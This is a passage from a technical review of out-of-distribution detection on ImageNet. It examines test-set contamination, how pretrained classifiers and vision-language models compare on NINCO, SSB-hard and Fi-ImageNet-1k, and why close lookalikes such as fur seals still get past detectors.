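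ImageNet-OOD is probably not as clean as NINCO. The last check covered only the 1,000 most suspicious images, so others may still contain incidental objects. For example, the classes include sushi, omelets and fried eggs, which people tend to photograph on plates. The set may also have covariate shift. Rozumnyi and colleagues argue that both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD include images collected outside the process that produced ImageNet-1K, and that a detector could exploit the difference.

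Hand-checking can also remove the outliers that a near-OOD test most needs, because the easiest way to avoid doubtful cases is to leave out everything that closely resembles a known class. ImageNet-OOD, for example, has no animals, so it can't contain a fur seal. Violas are a problem for a test because human labelers mix them up with violins, but someone relying on a detector might still want it to tell the two apart. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead kept close lookalikes in Fi-ImageNet-1k as long as annotators could agree on what the picture showed.

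### How OpenOOD v1.5 defines near-OOD

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined several of these sets into a standard benchmark. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD group contains SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of hand-picked photographs. The benchmark also reserves 5,000 images from ImageNet-1K and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for tuning, because earlier researchers had often tuned their detectors on the same outliers they later used for testing.

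When CIFAR-10 supplies the known classes, Zhang and colleagues sort outliers by what the images show, counting pictures of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. They decided this wouldn't work for ImageNet-1K, because its 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them in some way. Instead, they looked at how well existing detectors did on each outlier set and called the difficult sets near.

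This is a reasonable solution, but it means that the "near-OOD" label in ImageNet results depends on the detectors as much as on the images. Contamination can also affect the grouping. A set full of known objects will look difficult because detectors correctly accept many of its images, so it could end up in the near group even if its real outliers were easy to detect.

### What contamination does to a score

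Suppose that a share c of the images in a test set show a known object. The detector accepts a share a of these images and a share b of the real outliers. The FPR@95 that researchers measure on the whole set is then

$$\text{FPR@95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

but the number they want is b. If the detector treats the contaminated images like any other ID images, a is 0.95, and even a perfect detector that rejects every real outlier can't score below

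$$0.416 \times 0.95 \approx 39.5\%$$

on SSB-hard. Yet Rozumnyi and colleagues report 33.1% for EVA02-L with the best of their 21 detectors. It follows that this detector doesn't treat the contaminated images like other ID images, and must be rejecting quite a few pictures that do contain known objects. The audit's sampling error alone doesn't explain the gap, because at the lower end of the confidence interval the floor is still 34.6%. On Places the gap is much larger. The floor there is 56.5%, and EVA02-L scores 25.3%.

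The rejections are probably due to incidental objects. If a plane takes up a tiny part of a picture, the features will mostly describe the sky, and the picture won't look much like the airliners in the training set. Under the definition these test sets use, the picture shows a known object and is not an outlier, so rejecting it is an error, even though it improves the detector's score. Flagging it is arguably still sensible, since the classifier might well have missed the plane and returned a wrong label.

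A classifier that is better at finding the plane is more likely to accept the picture, which raises its FPR@95. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore warn that contamination penalises better models. The results of Rozumnyi and colleagues fit this concern, as contamination made the stronger network's lead look smaller than it was. Averaged over the full versions of the eleven older sets, the best FPR@95 is 56.7% for a plain ResNet-50 and 22.6% for EVA02-L, a ratio of about 2.5. On the pooled images that survived the audit, the figures are 51.6% and 12.2%, a ratio of more than four.

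### Scores after cleaning

The audit produced a small clean sample of each older set, and Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L on both these samples and the full sets. The floor in the table is the FPR@95 of a detector that rejects every real outlier but accepts 95% of the images with known objects.

| Set | Images with a known object | Floor | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, clean sample | Images in clean sample |
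|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 153 |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 40.2% | 15.1% | 172 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 33.1% | 24.0% | 208 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 383 |

Cleaning lowers the error on SSB-hard by a little over a quarter and on Species by more than 60%. Across all eleven older sets, the average error falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, which suggests that flaws in the test sets caused nearly half of the measured error.

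The change on SSB-hard results from two larger errors that partly cancel. Out of every 1,000 images in the full set, about 416 show a known object and 584 are real outliers. EVA02-L accepts 331 of the 1,000. If it accepts 24% of the real outliers, they account for 140 of the 331. The other 191, more than half of its apparent misses, show known objects and were correctly accepted. But it also rejected 225 images with known objects, which the full test counted as successes. Had it accepted 95% of the known objects and the same 24% of the outliers, it would have scored 53.5%. These numbers are approximate, because the best detector on the full set was ViM, which combines features with logits, while the best on the clean sample was the energy score. ViM must have accepted at least 24% of the clean sample, so if anything it rejected even more of the known objects.

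The intended difference in difficulty between SSB's easy and hard splits is also clearer on the clean samples. EVA02-L scores 30.0% on the easy split and 33.1% on the hard one with the full sets, but 7.3% and 24.0% with the clean samples. Distance in WordNet predicts difficulty for this model, and contamination had hidden most of the effect.

The results also fit OpenOOD's near/far grouping better after cleaning. Textures, a far-OOD set, has a higher error than NINCO when all its images are included (21.2% against 16.9%). On its clean sample, the error drops to 9.7%, and the other two far-OOD sets are below 5%. SSB-hard still has a higher error than all three far-OOD sets, so contamination isn't the only reason it belongs in the near group.

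The in-distribution (ID) images also needed cleaning. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 images in ImageNet-1K's validation set of 50,000 that show no known class, and another 980 that annotators couldn't decide on. They excluded all of these from the ID images for the scores above. A test that keeps them sets its FPR@95 threshold partly on outliers. If those images get low scores, they lower the threshold, and the detector accepts more outliers as ID.

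The clean scores are much less precise than the full ones. On SSB-hard, the detector accepted 50 of 208 images, or 24.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 30%. Those 208 images can cover at most 208 of the set's 980 classes. There are also two reasons to think that 24.0% is somewhat too low. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors on these same images, which favours a detector that did well on them by chance. The audit also dropped unclear images, some of which may have been real outliers that are hard for detectors too. Still, even the upper end of the interval is below the 33.1% on the full set, and even at the lower end, one of the strongest ImageNet classifiers would accept almost a fifth of the real outliers.

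## How well do pretrained models do on the harder test sets?

Large-scale pretraining also helps a great deal on ImageNet, but it leaves many more errors on some test sets than on others. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues compared eight ImageNet classifiers, using the same 21 post-hoc detectors and the same cleaned ID images for each. The table gives FPR@95 on four of their outlier sets, using the best detector for each classifier and set.

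| Backbone | Pretraining | Parameters | NINCO | SSB-hard | ImageNet-OOD | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None beyond ImageNet-1K | 26M | 59.4% | 73.1% | 64.1% | 31.4% |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 88M | 32.0% | 47.6% | 36.5% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 89M | 26.3% | 46.9% | 35.5% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K labels | 87M | 24.2% | 49.9% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
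| ConvNeXtV2-L | Self-supervised, then ImageNet-21K labels | 198M | 17.0% | 41.8% | 25.7% | 0.8% |
| EVA02-L | Self-supervised, then ImageNet-21K labels | 305M | 16.9% | 33.1% | 18.8% | 1.2% |
| DINOv2-g | Self-supervised, frozen | 1.1B | 29.3% | 48.5% | 40.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv3-7B | Self-supervised, frozen | 6.7B | 18.1% | 51.4% | 38.4% | 1.4% |

All seven pretrained networks beat ResNet-50 on every test set. EVA02-L accepts 72% fewer outliers than ResNet-50 on NINCO, 71% fewer on ImageNet-OOD and 55% fewer on SSB-hard, where contamination hides part of the gain. Very small differences in the table can be sampling error, which is about half a point on NINCO, so EVA02-L and ConvNeXtV2-L are tied there.

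### Choosing a detector in advance

A developer has to pick a detector before knowing what the outliers will be, and so should expect somewhat lower scores than these in practice. For EVA02-L, the best detector was Mahalanobis++ on NINCO, ViM on SSB-hard and the plants, and NECO on ImageNet-OOD. NECO measures how much of an image's feature vector lies along the main directions of the training data.

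Settling on one good detector may not raise the false positive rate much. On IN1k-OOD, relative Mahalanobis++, which combines the two fixes to the Mahalanobis distance, has an FPR@95 of about 53% with EVA02-L, compared with 48.2% for the best of the 21 detectors.

The choice of detector can change the error rate greatly. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 18 detectors on seven classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K. With a ViT-B/16, FPR@95 on NINCO ranged from 46.5% for the relative Mahalanobis distance to 95.8% for GradNorm, which scores images by the size of a gradient. A detector can work well on one network and fail on another. ASH, which removes small activations before computing the energy score, had an FPR@95 of 53.0% on ResNet-50, within a percentage point of the best detector, but 95.3% on the ViT.

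The improved Mahalanobis scores seem to be the safest choice. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a range of detectors on NINCO in 2023 and found that the relative Mahalanobis distance was the best or close to the best for most networks. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that some version of the Mahalanobis distance came within 2.3 points of the best detector on each of the eight backbones.

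### Size or kind of pretraining?

*In or Out?* (2023) also compared networks with and without larger pretraining. With MSP, error on NINCO fell roughly as accuracy on the known classes rose, and most pretrained networks did better partly because they were better classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the networks using each one's best detector, which nearly always relied on the features. With these detectors, the networks trained only on ImageNet-1K all performed at about the same level, regardless of their accuracy. Most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K gained more from the change of detector. One of them, a BiT with an accuracy of only 82%, clearly beat every network without larger pretraining.

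Other pretraining data helped less. Four CLIP image encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet, and an EfficientNet trained with the much larger JFT-300M dataset, were among the most accurate networks in the comparison, but their detection results were surprisingly poor. Pretraining can apparently improve a network's accuracy without giving it features that suit these detectors.

The newer results support pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Two architectures appear in both 2026 papers, pretrained on ImageNet-21K in one paper but not in the other. Each figure is again the FPR@95 of the best detector tested.

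| Architecture | NINCO, ImageNet-1K only | NINCO, with ImageNet-21K | SSB-hard, ImageNet-1K only | SSB-hard, with ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 46.5% | 24.2% | 82.2% | 49.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 46.2% | 26.3% | 67.3% | 46.9% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the pretrained ViT takes larger images, and Rozumnyi and colleagues cleaned their ID images and had three more detectors to choose from. But these differences seem unlikely to explain gaps of 20 to 32 points.

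Rozumnyi and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by testing seven networks on Fi-ImageNet-1k, each with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The pretrained version always had a lower FPR@95, by 4.7 points on average. The improvement ranged from 1.3 points for a DeiT3 (a Vision Transformer with a different training recipe) to 10.7 points for the standard ViT-B/16.

The training recipe matters a lot even when the architecture and the data are the same. When both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, DeiT3 was slightly more accurate than the standard ViT at the same image size, but its FPR@95 was eight points higher. Bitterwolf and colleagues had already found DeiT3 worse on NINCO.

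CLIP-pretrained models again did worse at out-of-distribution detection than their accuracy would suggest. Two CLIP encoders fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1K were eight points worse than the standard ViT on Fi-ImageNet-1k, with about the same accuracy. Adding an intermediate stage of training on ImageNet-12K, a large subset of ImageNet-21K, recovered 3.4 of those points while changing accuracy by at most 0.6 points. This suggests that learning many fine-grained categories helps, although the extra stage also gives the network more training images.

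Larger models also do better, at least within one family. Barkley and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv3, with 200 of the ImageNet classes as the known ones. Their single-Gaussian detector reached AUROCs of 70.0%, 80.0% and 90.8% on NINCO with the small, medium and large versions, and 71.4%, 79.5% and 86.5% on SSB-hard. These scores aren't comparable with those for all 1,000 classes.

Across model families, larger models don't reliably do better. DINOv3-7B has about 22 times as many parameters as EVA02-L, but it does slightly worse on NINCO, 18 points worse on SSB-hard and 20 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. It also has six times as many parameters as DINOv2-g and was trained on 12 times as many images, yet its error is 11 points lower only on NINCO and no lower on SSB-hard.

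DINOv3's uneven results have at least two possible explanations. Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a linear probe on each frozen DINO backbone, whereas the other pretrained networks came already fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so the gap may reflect fine-tuning as much as pretraining. EVA02-L may also have had an advantage on SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, because their outliers come from ImageNet-21K, whose labels it had already learned. Only one of NINCO's 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K.

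The NINCO and SSB-hard results also fit Barkley and colleagues' conclusion that better backbones make the choice of detector less important. The average gap between their two detectors shrank from 9.3 points with the small DINOv3 to 0.5 with the large one. But this compares only two detectors, and others still differ widely on a much larger backbone. With DINOv3-7B on Fi-ImageNet-1k, plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 93.0% of the outliers, compared with 64.4% for relative Mahalanobis++.

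### A detector designed for near outliers

Better detectors can still help. Shin and Kim observe that a near outlier activates the features typical of its predicted class almost as strongly as a real member does, so a detector that checks only whether those features are present will miss it. Their method, PLUS, checks whether the features occur in the usual proportions.

It first trains a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's features. This is a small network that learns 6,144 directions in feature space and approximates each image's features using no more than 32 of them. For each class c, PLUS then picks the 16 directions that are most active on that class's training images. Let Q_c be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions. The method projects the normalized features into this 16-dimensional space and computes a Mahalanobis distance there:

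$$z(x) = (v-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(v-\mu_c), \qquad v = Q_c^{\top}\hat\phi(x)$$

Here c is the predicted class, and the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c come from that class's projected training images. The ordinary Mahalanobis score uses one covariance matrix for all classes, because a single class has too few images to estimate a matrix with about a thousand rows. A few hundred images are enough in 16 dimensions, so each class can have its own covariance matrix.

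PLUS is meant to be combined with an existing detector. With both quantities rescaled to the same units on ID images, the combined score is

$$s_{\text{PLUS}}(x) = \tilde s(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tilde z(x)$$

Shin and Kim added it to 18 detectors on seven backbones, and the average AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO rose in all 126 cases. With Mahalanobis++, the average rose from 74.7% to 78.2% on ResNet-50 and from 79.9% to 81.1% on ViT-B/16. FPR@95 did not always improve. For MSP on a wide ResNet-50, it worsened from 65.3% to 67.0%. AUROC also fell slightly on some far outliers, mostly textures, by up to 1.8 points.

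Both the choice of directions and the separate covariances were necessary. With 16 random directions, adding the distance to Mahalanobis++ brought no improvement. With the right directions but one shared covariance, the gain on ResNet-50 almost disappeared.

The effect of PLUS is modest compared with that of pretraining. The lowest FPR@95 that Shin and Kim report with PLUS is 42.6% on NINCO and 62.6% on SSB-hard. Both results use ConvNeXt-B, but with different base detectors. ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K gets 26.3% and 46.9% without PLUS. Shin and Kim did not test any backbone with larger-scale pretraining, so it's unclear how much of the benefit would remain on a network like EVA02-L.

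### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can reject an image by comparing it with text, and their results depend heavily on the words used. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight of these models, from the original CLIP to the much larger SigLIP2. The table shows their average FPR@95.

| Text given to the model | NINCO | SSB-hard | ImageNet-OOD | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class names only (MCM) | 60.9% | 78.2% | 65.7% | 41.8% |
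| Known names and 5,000 WordNet words | 44.9% | 62.3% | 66.3% | 1.2% |
| Known names and about 19,600 lookalikes | 50.4% | 61.8% | 55.5% | 40.4% |
| Known names, WordNet words and lookalikes | 40.7% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 5.2% |
| Known names and the outliers' true names | 5.3% | 22.9% | 17.0% | not reported |

Given only the names of the known classes, the average vision-language model does worse than ResNet-50 on all four test sets. The gap is under two points on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, but about five on SSB-hard and ten on the plants. Adding negative labels helps, but which labels help depends on the outliers. The WordNet words least similar to the known classes, chosen as in NegLabel, nearly eliminate the errors on plants. This is probably because ImageNet-1K has few plant classes, so plant names are easy to find among distant words. The same words make no real difference on ImageNet-OOD.

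Rozumnyi and colleagues got the lookalikes by asking GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, for 20 things that people could easily confuse with each known class. For "german shepherd", the examples in the prompt are "dutch shepherd" and "bohemian shepherd". These labels lower the error on ImageNet-OOD by 10 points but barely affect the plants. Using both lists gives the best practical result on NINCO, SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD.

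A simpler approach, EOE, prompts a language model for 500 likely outliers for the whole class list at once. Its FPR@95 on NINCO averaged 46.8%, but the result depended on which names the model returned. The standard deviation across 30 runs was 11 points, so two developers using the same prompt could get detectors of very different quality.

In the last row of the table, as in Fort and colleagues' CLIP experiment, the models receive the names of the outlier classes in advance, so the result tests their features rather than a usable detector. Their average error on NINCO is 5.3%, far below EVA02-L's 16.9%, so they can tell most of the outliers from the known classes when they have the right names, but finding those names beforehand is hard.

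The 22.9% on SSB-hard needs more caution because it is well below that set's contamination floor of 39.5%, so the models must be rejecting many pictures that contain a known object. A picture labeled "table knife" matches that label well even if it also shows a plate.

*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) does not need the known class names. It sorts the ID training images into 4,000 clusters by their CLIP features. It then matches each image to the closest of about 79,000 WordNet nouns and adjectives, and names each cluster after its most common match. Several clusters can get the same name, so using more clusters than classes does no harm. The roughly 1,500 distinct cluster names serve as the known labels, and all the other words serve as negative labels. The score is the same ratio of similarities that NegLabel uses.

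This approach has the advantage of keeping negative labels that are close to the known classes. For example, "fur seal" stays on the list of negatives unless a cluster is assigned that name. In the paper's tests, discarding the closest negatives lowered AUROC.

With a large CLIP model, ViT-H, ClusterMine had an FPR@95 of 30.3% on NINCO and 38.3% on ImageNet-OOD. MCM had 49.0% and 47.4% with the same model, although it had the true class names. The backbone again makes a large difference, as ClusterMine's FPR@95 on NINCO was 54.0% with the much smaller ViT-B version of the original CLIP. With that model, its FPR@95 on SSB-hard was 68.5%. Even ClusterMine's ViT-H result on NINCO would beat only one of the seven pretrained classifiers in the first table, SwinV2-B.

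### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models offer another way to avoid having to find the right words in advance, because they can name what is in a picture without choosing from a prepared list. A model could recognize a fur seal, for example, even if nobody had thought to list it. One could therefore show the model an image and the known class names and ask whether any name fits.

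Rozumnyi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in this way while building Fi-ImageNet-1k. They gave it all 1,000 class names and told it to pick one or indicate that none fit, and to add a more specific label of its own. The human annotators saw its answer alongside four other kinds of evidence. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-5.4 and the annotators agreed, so it doesn't show how good a detector the model would be.

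The prompt told GPT-5.4 to consider only the most prominent object, so NINCO and similar sets would not test it fairly. They define an outlier as an image with no known object anywhere. If GPT-5.4 followed the prompt and rejected a picture of the sky with a small plane in it, that would be an error by their definition. Fi-ImageNet-1k would also be a biased test, because the people who decided its correct labels had seen GPT-5.4's answers.

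The results are also hard to compare with those of ordinary detectors. A model that answers only yes or no has one rate of accepted ID images and one rate of accepted outliers, with no threshold to adjust. If it rejected 10% of the ID images, comparing its error on outliers with another detector's FPR@95 would favor it, because FPR@95 is measured with only 5% of ID images rejected. A fair comparison would require the model to give a graded confidence for each image, or the other detectors to use a threshold that rejects the same share of ID images.

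### Which sets are close to solved?

Pretrained classifiers have essentially solved the plant test set. All seven score between 0.8% and 1.7%, below the set's contamination floor of 2.4%, so a lower score would be little evidence that a detector finds outliers better. The same networks are close to solving OpenImage-O, where they score between 5.5% and 10.0%. Contamination alone could account for about 4.7 points of those scores.

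Pretrained models still have clear room for improvement on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. EVA02-L accepts about one outlier in six on NINCO and slightly more on ImageNet-OOD, despite AUROCs of 96.7% and 96.2%. Good pretrained detectors get similar AUROCs on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where FPR@95 is also often between 10% and 20%. On ImageNet-OOD, the next best backbone accepts more than a quarter of the outliers.

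SSB-hard is further from solved. Its full score is hard to interpret, but EVA02-L accepts 24.0% of the outliers even on the small clean sample. IN1k-OOD, an older set with classes drawn at random from ImageNet-21K, appears to be harder. Even after the audit, EVA02-L accepts 35.7% of the 235 remaining images. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, where annotators deliberately kept close lookalikes, all these classifiers accept more than 60% of the outliers.

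## Which outliers still get through, and why?

Average error rates hide large differences between kinds of outlier. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on NINCO in 2023 was the Mahalanobis distance on a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It accepted 27.5% of the outliers on average across the 64 classes. It accepted fewer than a tenth of the images in nearly half of the classes, but more than half of the images in 17 classes, and those 17 account for about 70% of the average error.

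The table shows the share of images accepted in seven of the classes. Both networks had pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Outlier | Often taken for | ViT, Mahalanobis | ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | ConvNeXt, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% | 87% | 78% |
| Donuts | Bagel | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% | 83% | 85% |
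| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% | 75% | 72% |
| Long-tailed silverfish | not reported | 8% | 92% | 35% |
| Gramophone | not reported | 0% | 88% | 0% |

The first five classes each closely resemble a known class, and all three detectors do badly on them. The fur seal is the worst case. The threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) images, and the ViT detector accepts fur seals slightly more often than that. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried eleven detectors on this ViT. Ten accepted at least 95% of the fur seals, and the other, ViM, accepted 76%.

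Average error can fall without improvement on these classes. On the same ViT, replacing MSP with MaxLogit lowered the average error from 51.9% to 37.8%, but most of the gain came from classes that were already fairly easy. The error for Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo, one of the hard classes, rose from 68% to 88%.

### Why the fur seal passes

The photographs contain enough information to identify the animal. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a ViT classifier on them using the full list of ImageNet-21K labels, which includes "fur seal". It labeled 92% of the images "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion".

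That classifier is closely related to the detector's network, but the detector's network was trained further on the 1,000 labels of ImageNet-1K. The extra training may have weakened the features that separate the two animals, since none of the labels requires them. Or the features may still be there but contribute too little to the score, as in Ren and colleagues' CIFAR experiment.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found evidence of both problems in four networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of outliers, then tested it on new images from the same sets. Ordinary detectors never see the outliers in advance, so this classifier's performance is a rough upper limit on what they could achieve with the same features. Even this classifier couldn't cleanly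 separate the harder outliers, so the features lacked some of the necessary information, or at least didn't contain it in a form that a linear classifier can use.

They then restricted the Mahalanobis distance to a small number of directions (32 to 256), choosing the number that worked best for each outlier set. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the two Vision Transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier. But the best directions depended on the outliers. The 32 that worked best for ImageNet-OOD on one ViT made the detector worse on textures and plants, so a developer who doesn't know what the outliers will be can't choose the right directions.

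A smaller experiment shows how a network's features can lack the information needed to detect an outlier. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as outliers. The Mahalanobis distance got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so training did little to encourage it to learn one.

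Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained on ID data to find outliers is fundamentally flawed, because an unusual feature vector doesn't necessarily mean an unknown class. This seems too strong in general, since EVA02-L rejects about five in six of the outliers in NINCO, but the argument is convincing for close lookalikes. A fur seal differs from the average sea lion, but most sea lions also differ from that average, and the training labels don't show which differences separate species and which are ordinary variation within one.

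### Outliers from inside ImageNet

Fi-ImageNet-1k, the test set that Rozumnyi and colleagues built, contains many more cases like the fur seal. Its 655 images, in 522 classes, come from the ImageNet-1K validation set, where they were mistakenly labeled as known classes. Because the outliers and the ID images were collected in the same way, a detector is less able to exploit differences in style or source.

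The project depended on an earlier review of the validation set. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators recheck all 50,000 images, working through groups of related classes with suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and 3.8% of the images showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

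Rozumnyi and colleagues began with 2,597 images to which this review had not assigned a class. The reviewers had marked 474 of them as showing no known class and the other 2,123 as uncertain. A new group of annotators then went through three stages:

1. Two annotators judged every image independently. They saw a label suggested by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and the classes that earlier reviewers had often confused with the original one. To call an image an outlier, they had to find no known object anywhere in it and give the outlier a name.
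2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them to look at the image again. Unless all three reached the same verdict, they marked it as ambiguous.

The final labels were 655 outliers, 962 images that showed a known object, and 980 ambiguous images, which were dropped. The first review had been unreliable. Of the 474 images marked in that review as showing no known class, only 205 were clear outliers, while 197 contained a known object.

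The 980 ambiguous images are 38% of the candidates. Some are corrupted or show no clear object, and others show something the annotators couldn't identify even with this help. Dropping them makes the remaining labels more reliable. It also leaves only outliers that people could name, which matters for the experiment with names below.

The annotators marked 358 of the outliers as close siblings of the labeled class. They include a tayra (a relative of the weasel) labeled "weasel", a black-footed cat labeled "lynx" and a diesel locomotive labeled "electric locomotive". The other 297 are less predictable. One is a cloudy sky labeled "wool", and another is a hexagonal pattern labeled "honeycomb".

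No supervised classifier does well on this set. The lowest FPR@95 is 64.4%, from the DINOv3-7B linear probe with relative Mahalanobis++. EVA02-L effectively ties it at 65.0%, since the standard error with 655 images is nearly two points. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 22 more classifiers, and none did better. Pretraining also helps much less here than on the older sets. EVA02-L accepts only 19% fewer of these outliers than ResNet-50, compared with 72% fewer on NINCO.

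Vision-language models can do better, but only with suitable negative labels. The table shows the average FPR@95 of eight models and the FPR@95 of the best one, SigLIP2-g.

| Text given to the model | Average | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| Known names only, best of seven scores | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| Known names and 5,000 WordNet words | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Known names and 500 outliers listed by GPT-5.4 (EOE) | 70.2% | 64.6% |
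| Known names and about 19,600 lookalikes | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Known names, WordNet words and lookalikes | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| Known names and the outliers' true names | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The WordNet words help little because NegLabel picks the ones least similar to the known classes, and those are unlikely to include "tayra". The lookalikes GPT-5.4 suggested work much better, but the best setup a developer could use in practice still accepts 51.2% of the outliers.

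### What the true names show

The last row of the table is an oracle experiment, in which the model gets information it wouldn't have in practice. Like NegLabel, the model scores each image by the share of total similarity that falls on the 1,000 known names, but its only negative labels are the 522 names that the annotators gave to the outliers.

A single name can make a large difference. Suppose an image of a tayra has a similarity of 0.27 to "weasel" and 0.24 to the closest negative label, with all other names too far away to matter. With the temperature at 0.01, the score is

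$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{24}} \approx 0.95$$

and the detector will probably accept the image. If the negative labels also include "tayra", with a similarity of 0.30, the score becomes

$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{24}+e^{30}} \approx 0.05$$

and the detector will probably reject it. The image and its features are the same in both cases.

With the true names, the average error falls from 58.6% to 13.8%, and five of the eight models get below 10%. Rozumnyi and colleagues infer that current vision-language models have good enough features to solve the benchmark, and that the bottleneck is finding the right negative labels.

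The experiment shows that most of these outliers are distinguishable from the known classes in the models' feature spaces. But supplying the true names turns detection into ordinary classification with a longer list of classes, since the model only has to decide whether a picture looks more like a tayra or a weasel. The 92% result for fur seals has the same limitation, because that classifier had "fur seal" on its list. Neither result shows that a detector could use these features to flag an unfamiliar animal without being given its name.

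The oracle's names are also unusually good. There are 522 names for 655 images, so most names belong to only one image, and some, such as "cloud-filled sky", are almost captions. The list contains a name for every outlier and very little else. A practical list would have to be far longer to cover unseen outliers, and long lists cause errors of their own.

In examples from Ansari and colleagues, CLIP rates an ImageNet photograph of a beach as more similar to "costa rica" (0.315) than to "beach" (0.275), and a picture of a bee on a flower as more similar to "tickseed sunflower" than to "bee". Labels like these lower the scores of ID images, so accepting 95% of ID images requires a lower threshold, which lets more outliers through. NegRefine uses a language model to remove labels that are proper nouns or subcategories of known classes, and adjusts the score for images that match several labels.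 With a small CLIP model, this lowers FPR@95 on NINCO from 68.7% to 62.0%.

The lookalike lists seem to run into the same problem. When Rozumnyi and colleagues increased the number of lookalikes per class, the error on NINCO kept falling, from 49.9% with five to 40.6% with 60. On Fi-ImageNet-1k it leveled off at around 59% with 20 to 40 per class, then rose to 60.9% with the full list, about 74 per class. The longer lists presumably contained more of the right names, but also more names that match ID images. Adding the 522 true names to the full list of lookalikes could separate the two effects, but Rozumnyi and colleagues don't report this test. If the error stayed near 14%, missing names would be the main problem, but if it rose a lot, the unwanted names would matter too.

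The features also matter. With the same true names, the error ranges from 6.0% for SigLIP2-g to 33.6% for the smallest CLIP model. The vocabulary is probably the larger obstacle for the strongest vision-language models, but the experiment doesn't test supervised classifiers. Li and colleagues' results with a linear classifier suggest that the features are part of the problem for some supervised classifiers.

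### Is the test unfairly hard?

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains only images that an earlier labeling process got wrong, so the high error rates may result from how the images were selected. The 64.4% figure is not the share of all outliers that a good detector misses.

But the selection depended on errors in ImageNet's labels, not on the detectors under test. ImageNet-O is more open to the objection, because its builders kept only images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class. Images like those in Fi-ImageNet-1k also make up 1.3% of a validation set that was supposed to contain none. Close siblings don't explain all of the difficulty. When vision-language models use only the known class names and the MCM score, they accept an average of 83.1% of the siblings, but also 75.6% of the other outliers.

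Rozumnyi and colleagues argue that the images must be difficult because they passed a human check when ImageNet was built, but that check was not very strict. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that annotators could fail to reject wrong images and had trouble telling some pairs of classes apart, which would explain how an image of a cloudy sky was accepted as wool.

A more serious concern is that ImageNet's training images went through the same weak check. If some of the training images labeled "weasel" show tayras, the classifier has learned to call tayras weasels, and a detector that accepts a tayra is only reflecting its training data. It's hard to say how common this is. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that a model's predictions agreed with about 90% of the training labels, but the other 10% could be mistakes by the model or in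 the labels.

Volkov and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Switching to the corrected validation labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.1 points but EVA-02's by only 0.05. EVA-02 gave a correct label for about 34% of the 4,150 validation images that show a known class but originally had the wrong label. The new labels could only help on the other images, yet its total accuracy hardly changed, so it must have given the original, wrong label for at least about as many of the 4,150 mislabeled images.

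This would happen if EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labeling mistakes, but also if the images were simply hard to tell apart. Training a classifier on cleaned labels and testing it on Fi-ImageNet-1k would help distinguish these explanations. Volkov and colleagues corrected only the validation set, so their labels can't yet be used for this training.

### Blank images

Some detectors also fail on images that look nothing like any known class. NINCO comes with 17 kinds of synthetic image, 400 of each, including plain colors, stripes, random noise and photographs with their pixels shuffled. Bitterwolf and colleagues call these unit tests, meaning simple checks that any good detector should pass. The table gives the share of images accepted in five of the tests.

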